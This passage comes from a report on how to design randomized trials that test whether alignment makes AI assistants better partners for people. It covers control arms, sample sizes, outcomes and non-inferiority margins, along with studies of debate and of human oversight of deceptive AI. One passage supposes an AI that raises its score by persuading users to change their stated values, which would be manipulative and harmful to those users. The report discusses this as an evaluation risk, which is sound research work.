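Raters who saw the debate were not detectably more or less accurate than unaided raters, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. Raters who saw the single write-up were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Compared with the write-up group, raters who saw the debate look well protected against the AI's mistakes, though they also missed out on its help when it was right. Overall, they did significantly worse than raters who saw the evidence without any argument (p = 0.003).

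So debate here was useless, protective or inferior, depending on the control. The comparison with unaided raters makes the "protective" reading doubtful, because people who ignored both write-ups would have produced the same result. Jain and colleagues suspect this may have happened.

This is a weak test of debate in general. Neither side could answer the other, and nobody had trained the AI to win arguments, which Bowman and colleagues describe as part of the full method. Jain and colleagues read the earlier experiments as showing that debate helps only when the debaters have information the judge lacks, such as a text only they have read. Their raters could search the web themselves.

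A developer may also want to compare debate with what it would replace. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using methods like debate in production, so the control that represents current practice is ordinary human raters, AI raters or a mix of the two.

### Two larger tests in 2026

Jain has since led two follow-up studies on wider sets of tasks, and neither replicated the clear gain from combining people with an AI. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on questions that included science, long documents and spotting deception. On the 952 test questions used for the combination, a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time, the AI 68.9% and the best combination 69.3%. The best combination got only about four more questions right than the AI alone, and the study was far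 too small to establish a gain of that size.

People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect way of choosing between them would have gained much more than 0.4 points. But it was hard to know when to choose the people's answers. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Splitting each question into smaller ones for people to answer didn't help on those tasks either, partly because the AI asked about the wrong things. Given a conversation about gardening, it might ask people about the gardening advice but not whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

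*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) studied 3,957 questions closer to the work of overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or a model was lying. It left out tasks on which AI already did very well. Committees of three people got 62.5% right and Anthropic's Sonnet got 65.3%. Always picking the right answer when either the committee or Sonnet had it would have given 78.0%. But even with the best method of choosing picked in hindsight for each of 260 set-ups, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

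The study also shows what a comparison with unaided people can miss. One form of help gave raters three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. Committee accuracy slipped from 62.5% to 61.7%, which looks like no effect. In fact the committees improved by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8.

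A second method, which divided the question into parts, raised the overall score to 64.5%, so it counts as augmentation. But accuracy on the questions that the method's AI, Gemini, got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. With both methods, people caught about two fifths fewer of the AI's errors, and catching those errors is why people check the AI. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first method and to 84.9% with the second, while it rose on safe ones. Shi and colleagues caution that these are observational comparisons, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

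Another control that suits this kind of work replaces the person with a second AI. Shi and colleagues calculated how well each pairing could do if it always chose the better of its two answers. Sonnet and Gemini together would have reached 74.9% on the test questions, while either model paired with people would have reached 78% to 79%, because the two models tended to make the same mistakes. This difference is a better argument for keeping people than their score when working alone, although nobody in the study found a way to achieve the gain.

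### Judging safety research

The hardest work to check has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. The only available standard was the opinion of people who do such research. Ten of them scored 135 AI-written proposals, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

The final test has only 92 pairs of proposals, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. The other models did about as well as guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

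People are the better partner on this test, but their 17-point advantage over the AI could be much smaller on everyday proposals. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They used that researcher's preference as the label, and the 77% baseline is how often the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion agreed with it. Before discussion and without any filter for confidence, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs.

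Neither the researchers nor the models had much chance to do their best. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either group had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers could talk to a colleague and change their minds, while the models judged alone.

The better partner may differ between related tasks. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts designed a series of experiments on a fixed problem. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the experts' level with less than half the computing power (a factor of 2.3, interval 1.15 to 4.37). A laboratory might reasonably use people as the baseline for choosing research projects and an AI as the baseline for designing the experiments.

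Baig and colleagues scored people and models separately, so their results don't show what a researcher would do with a model's advice. If the two made independent errors, they would disagree on about 45% of pairs, with the researcher right on 31% and the model on 14%. A researcher who always knew when to defer to the model would rise from 77% to 91% accuracy, and one who always deferred would fall to 60%. A team arm would show where real researchers fall between those figures, and whether they do worse with the model than without it.

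The natural control for that arm is a researcher who discusses the proposals with a colleague. It isn't clear how strong this control would be. In the original data, agreement among the most confident judgments was 59% before discussion and 68% after, but agreement across all judgments was 53% before and 49% after.

Scoring the team would be harder than running it. If the researcher changed their preference because the AI pointed out a real flaw that the other researchers had missed, the change would count as a mistake under the answer key. To credit the team for being right, somebody would have to carry out both projects and see which one they learned more from.

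## A trial that could support a claim about alignment

A single trial can have several controls. According to *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), the International Conference on Harmonisation's guidance for drug regulators, trials with more than one kind of control group are increasingly common, and no kind suits every situation. The FDA guidance cited at the start is the American edition of this document. People who favour different controls for human-AI teams mostly want to answer different questions, so researchers can resolve much of the dispute by running all the arms and stating which comparison supports which claim.

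### The arms

Researchers would randomly assign people to at least three groups. Everyone would keep their usual tools, such as a search engine and manuals, so no group would lose a tool by getting an AI. One group would have only those tools, one would also get the less aligned AI, and one would also get the aligned AI. This resembles what ICH calls an add-on study, in which every patient gets the standard treatment and some also get the new drug.

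The two AIs need the same interface and description and should differ only in the alignment step, like the AIs that the least aligned and recalibrated groups used in Corvelo Benz and colleagues' card game.

Each AI also does the task alone, on the same questions and with the same marking. This is easy to add because it needs no participants, and the researchers can repeat it many times. Even so, most of the experiments in the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues did not include it.

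An unaided arm is harder to maintain, as METR found with programmers who didn't want to give up AI. ICH describes a compromise for drug trials in which one group takes a placebo only briefly at the start. In an AI trial, one group could work unaided for the first day and then get its tools back. That would show what people can do alone on the first day, but not how much they would have improved by the last day if they had kept working alone.

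The table uses the invented scores from the start of the report.

| Claim | Comparison that supports it | Result in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment helps the team | Aligned team − less aligned team | 75 − 70 = +5 |
| This product beats current practice | Aligned team − people with usual tools | 75 − 66 = +9 |
| The less aligned AI already helps | Less aligned team − people with usual tools | 70 − 66 = +4 |
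| The team beats either partner | Aligned team − the higher of unaided people and the aligned AI alone | 75 − 80 = −5 |
| Alignment helps teams more than it helps the AI alone | (Aligned team − less aligned team) − (aligned AI alone − less aligned AI alone) | 5 − (−2) = +7 |
| Alignment reduces harm without making the work worse | Aligned team against less aligned team, on harm and on performance | Needs a measure of harm |

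A fall in the AI's solo score can also produce a positive result for the fifth claim, so such a result doesn't mean that alignment helped the team. Researchers should make the fifth claim only if the first also holds.

Testing the fourth claim requires a condition in which people work unaided. If people have their usual tools instead, the researchers can still say whether the team beats both the AI alone and people as they work now, provided they word the claim that way.

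### How many people

To plan a comparison of two equal arms, researchers need to know how large an effect they want to detect. If d is that effect in standard deviations, the number of people per arm is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which finds an effect 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With a stricter threshold of 0.005, 1.96 becomes 2.81 and the trial needs about 70% more people. The next table applies both thresholds to the invented scores, again with a standard deviation of 15 points.

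| Difference to detect | In standard deviations | People per arm, 5% test | People per arm, 0.5% test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 points (aligned team against unaided people) | 1.00 | 16 | 27 |
| 9 points (aligned team against usual tools) | 0.60 | 44 | 74 |
| 7.5 points | 0.50 | 63 | 107 |
| 5 points (the alignment effect) | 0.33 | 142 | 240 |
| 3 points | 0.20 | 393 | 666 |

A trial large enough to show the benefit of having an AI can easily be too small to show the benefit of aligning it, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The average gain over people alone in the 2026 meta-analysis was 0.53 standard deviations, which takes 56 people per arm to detect. If alignment adds 0.2 standard deviations, a trial of that size has less than a one in five chance of detecting the improvement. It would also exaggerate any improvement it did detect, because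 with so few people a difference has to reach about 0.37 standard deviations to be significant.

Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, the median sample size was 110. With 55 people in each of two arms, a trial can reliably detect an effect of about 0.53 standard deviations. The typical study could therefore detect an average benefit from having an AI, but would probably miss a modest effect of alignment.

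Testing whether alignment helps one group of users more than another takes still more people. Suppose 284 people, half of them novices and half experts, are split evenly between the two AIs. The standard error of the alignment effect is 1.8 points over everyone, but the standard error of the difference between the novices' effect and the experts' effect is 3.6 points, because each of the four averages comes from only 71 people. Halving that error takes four times as many people, so if novices gained 7.5 points from alignment and experts 2.5, the trial would need about 1,130 people to detect the 5-point difference.

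When people work in groups, researchers have to treat each group as one observation. A trial the size of the film-plot experiment, with 33 or 34 groups per AI, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more in the groups' joint work.

A trial can use fewer people if its arms are unequal. ICH suggests making the placebo group smaller when the main interest is in comparing two active drugs. With the 0.5% test, a trial could put 240 people in each AI arm and only 44 in the usual-tools arm, and still have 80% power to detect both the 5-point alignment effect and the 9-point lead over current practice. That makes 524 people instead of 720. A cautious researcher would add some people to the usual-tools arm, since the real lead might be less than 9 points.

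Having each person use both AIs reduces the required sample more. If people's scores with the two AIs correlate at 0.5, 71 people are enough to detect the 5-point effect at the 5% significance level, compared with 284 in separate groups. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a study of this kind, in which 182 people each used four versions of a chatbot to fact-check encyclopedia articles. One version only supported the user's goal of correcting errors. Another also simplified the text, which conflicted with that goal. Testing each version on a separate group of 182 would have required 728 people.

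If each person uses both AIs, the first can affect how they use the second. Someone just misled by a bad chatbot may distrust a good one. People may also work out which AI is which, and ICH warns that this problem is particularly relevant when patients take both drugs in turn. Separate groups are safer for a trial long enough for trust to build up.

### Choosing the outcome

Researchers also have to decide which outcomes to measure. An aligned AI might make people more accurate, earn more of their trust, do less harm or fit their values better. These outcomes can diverge, as trust and performance did in Bhat and Shi's second experiment, and as satisfaction and the quality of purchases did in Liang's.

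*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes a system that switches between two AIs, one specialised in building trust and the other in correcting the person's errors. Team accuracy was up to 9% higher than with a single AI trained for its own accuracy, although each specialist was less accurate alone. A trial that scored only trust or only corrected errors would favour the AI specialised in that measure.

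Drug trials have the same difficulty. ICH's example is drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack, which can prevent deaths but also cause strokes. A stronger drug might look better if the trial counts only deaths, and worse if it counts deaths and disabling strokes together. Timing also matters, since scoring dental pain early favours a fast painkiller and scoring it late favours a long-lasting one.

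Researchers should name one main outcome before the trial starts, so that they can't measure several and report whichever came out best. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* allows researchers to combine several measures into one score if they fix and justify the weights in advance. If they change the main outcome later, they should report both versions.

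Graders should also score every arm the same way, without knowing which arm an answer came from. The marking scheme shouldn't reward an AI merely for producing more of something, such as text. The guidelines recommend testing the scheme on sample answers first.

Fit with a person's own values is the hardest outcome to score consistently, because the right answer differs from person to person. Bhat and Shi handled this by asking people for their priorities beforehand and using those as the weights. Asking afterwards would let the AI raise its score by changing people's values to suit its advice. Suppose someone starts out putting 70% of the weight on health and 30% on time, and finishes the mission with 40% of their health and 60% of their time. Their score is 46. If the AI has persuaded them to put only 40% on health and 60% on time, and the researchers ask for the weights afterwards, the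 score becomes 52.

### Less harm without worse work

Developers often want alignment to prevent harm and would be content if performance stayed the same. To support the claim that alignment achieves both, a trial needs one test showing that harm fell and another showing that performance didn't fall by much.

Showing that alignment reduces serious harm can take a great many people, because such harm is usually rare. If 10% of people with the less aligned AI follow a dangerous piece of advice and alignment halves that rate, a trial needs about 430 people per arm to detect the difference. If alignment halves a 1% rate, the trial needs about 4,700 per arm. Researchers can raise the rate by choosing tasks with many opportunities for harm, but then the trial compares the two AIs on such tasks and doesn't measure how often people come to harm in ordinary use.

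For performance, the researchers need a non-inferiority test, because a small trial will often find no significant difference even when there is a real loss. They decide beforehand on a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and then check whether the confidence interval rules out a loss that large. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the aligned team scores half a point lower than the less aligned one. With 883 people per arm, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.9, so the aligned AI passes. With 142 per arm, it runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 3, so the aligned AI fails, although the difference isn't significant in either case.

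The choice of margin can decide the result. Under ICH's rule, the margin can't be larger than the smallest benefit the older drug reliably has over a placebo. In the invented example, the less aligned AI gives people a 4-point lead over their usual tools. With a 5-point margin, the aligned AI could pass even if people did no better with it than with their usual tools. If earlier trials show only that the lead is between 2 and 6 points, the margin should be 2 at most, and ICH expects researchers to set it lower so that the new treatment keeps a good part of the benefit. A trial with a 1-point margin would need about 3,500 people per arm.

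A poorly run trial is also more likely to pass a non-inferiority test. If participants ignore the chatbot, both teams will score the same whether or not alignment matters. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) randomly assigned physicians to work with or without AI. Where physicians measurably used the AI, they exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their answers. Two quite different AIs might look equivalent in a trial like that.

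ICH calls a trial's ability to tell a better treatment from a worse one its assay sensitivity, and recommends a third arm to check it. Even researchers interested only in alignment therefore have a reason to include an arm of people working with their usual tools. If teams with the less aligned AI outperform that arm, they were evidently benefiting from the AI. With 883 people in each AI arm, about 130 in the usual-tools arm would be enough to detect the 4-point lead.

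That check covers performance but not harm. ICH says that to conclude a drug doesn't have a particular side effect, researchers should ordinarily include another drug known to cause it, so that they can tell whether the trial could detect it. An AI made misaligned on purpose could serve the same purpose. It is a poor control for measuring the benefit of alignment, but if it harms people no more than the other two AIs do, the trial's measure of harm isn't working. For ethical reasons, researchers could use it only in tasks where the harm is mild or simulated.

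### What carries over from drug trials

ICH lists five types of control group, and four of them have a useful counterpart in trials of alignment.

| Control in a drug trial | Nearest counterpart | How well it carries over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placebo | The less aligned AI | Well, if the two AIs match in everything else |
| No treatment | Unaided people, or people with only their usual tools | Well, but people know they have no AI |
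| Different dose | The same AI with more or less alignment | Well, where researchers can vary it by degrees |
| Another active drug | An older AI, or a human teammate | Well for choosing a product, badly for isolating alignment |
| Patients from outside the trial | Scores from an earlier study | Badly |

The less aligned AI is a placebo only with respect to alignment. In other respects it is an active treatment, and ICH points out that two active drugs always differ by less than a drug and a placebo, so comparing them takes larger samples. A trial comparing a more aligned AI with a less aligned one should therefore use a larger sample than placebo-controlled trials usually do.

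When participants know they have no AI, ICH's advice for untreated control groups applies, so the trial should use objective outcomes and graders who don't know which condition each participant was in.

The ICH guidance on doses also applies to experiments like the one by Kirk and colleagues, who gave people an AI at five levels of warmth. According to the guidance, a rising trend across doses can show that a drug works even if no two doses differ significantly. But if all the doses give the same result and no group had a dose of zero, nobody can tell whether they all worked or none did. A trial of several degrees of alignment should therefore include a group that uses the AI without the alignment step.

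A control group from outside the trial, such as last year's, is a poor comparison because people and tools change so fast. ICH would restrict such controls to dramatic effects on diseases with a very predictable course. It notes that untreated patients from old records tend to fare worse than untreated patients in a randomized trial, which makes the new drug look better than it is. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that even the same participants would perform differently six months later, because they would have got used to language models.

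ICH also describes factorial trials, which test two treatments on the same patients. One such trial showed that aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug each reduced deaths after a heart attack. Researchers could likewise test feedback alongside the two AIs by telling half the people in each arm the right answer after every case. Everyone's results would then help estimate both the effect of alignment and the effect of feedback. Finding out whether feedback changes the effect of alignment would again take about four times as many people.

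### The guidelines of May 2026

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines, several of which bear on the choice of control. Researchers should justify the control condition and be able to state their finding in a sentence that names the people, task, effect, period and alternative. For a trial of alignment, such a sentence might read: "Among trainee accountants checking tax returns, being assigned the model with the alignment step raised accuracy by 5 points (95% interval 2.3 to 7.7) over two weeks, compared with being assigned the same model without it." A claim only that alignment improves human-AI teams leaves out the alternative, so a reader can't tell which row of the table of claims the evidence belongs to.

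Under the guidelines, researchers should also keep the model version fixed. A researcher running a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer access the earlier version. Such an update would be especially damaging in a trial of alignment, because refusals are one of the things alignment changes. If the update reached only one arm, the arms would no longer differ only in the way the researchers intended. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping their own copy.

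Researchers need to monitor contamination even when both arms have an AI, because people may switch to another chatbot they prefer. If 30% of people in each arm did so and ignored the AI they were given, a 5-point alignment effect would shrink to 3.5 points, and the trial would need 289 people per arm instead of 142. The guidelines recommend logging what people use and comparing the groups as assigned before adjusting for use.

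For new causal claims, the guidelines set the significance threshold at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, on the grounds that early false positives would set a bad precedent for a young field. They allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. They also recommend grading evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of significant or not significant. These standards seem right for a published claim that an alignment method works. But a firm choosing between two equally priced versions of a chatbot could sensibly act on much weaker evidence, because it has to pick one anyway.

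According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow the guidelines turn out better. The paper also contains little about alignment. Its examples of control conditions are no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool and standard practice. A less aligned version of the same AI fits only loosely as an alternative tool.

### Cost and outdated models

One objection is that few research groups have the resources to run such a trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory and reports that studies like it can take months to plan and run. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days trying to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had the internet without AI. Three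 people with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one without. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large about half the time.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for studies of this kind, because people vary too much and the outcome is too hard to measure. They prefer to watch closely how people use the AI and where it fails. That can be very informative. In early trials, for instance, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

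The argument is even stronger for alignment than for having an AI at all. If 50% of people succeeded with the less aligned AI and 60% with the aligned one, a trial would need nearly 390 people per arm, each occupying a laboratory for three days. This is a reason to test alignment on tasks that need less laboratory time, but it doesn't justify claiming an effect from too few people. Observing ten people can suggest how an aligned AI might help, but ten are too few to show that it does.

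The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed several ways to cut costs. Laboratories could share a library of tested tasks. AI agents could stand in for participants in a pilot, though not in the trial, to find badly designed tasks before anyone pays real people. Companies that release a product in stages could let researchers compare users who get it earlier with those who get it later. This last proposal would supply thousands of participants at little cost, but a new release usually changes much more than alignment. The comparison would show whether alignment improves human-AI teams only if the alignment step were the only change in the release.

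The other objection is that the models will be out of date before the results appear. One interviewee complained that when reviewers ask about a newer model, researchers can't simply rerun the study like a benchmark, because they would have to recruit new participants. Keeping a fixed copy of the model lets others check the result, but the model will still be out of date.

The objection is serious for a firm choosing a product, because last year's chatbot may no longer be on sale. It matters less for a claim about alignment, because developers can apply the same training step to the next model. It is unclear whether the step would have the same effect on that model. A more capable model might need the step less, or its users might rely on the model more and suffer more from any misalignment.

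Repeating the trial on a newer model is the only direct way to find out whether the effect still holds, and the repeat should be larger than the original. According to the guidelines, replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as those in the first study. If the first trial found an effect of 5 points and the true effect is 2.5, the second needs about 566 people per arm instead of 142. Researchers could also test the alignment step on two models of different ages in the same trial. An effect in both would give a developer some reason to expect it in a third.
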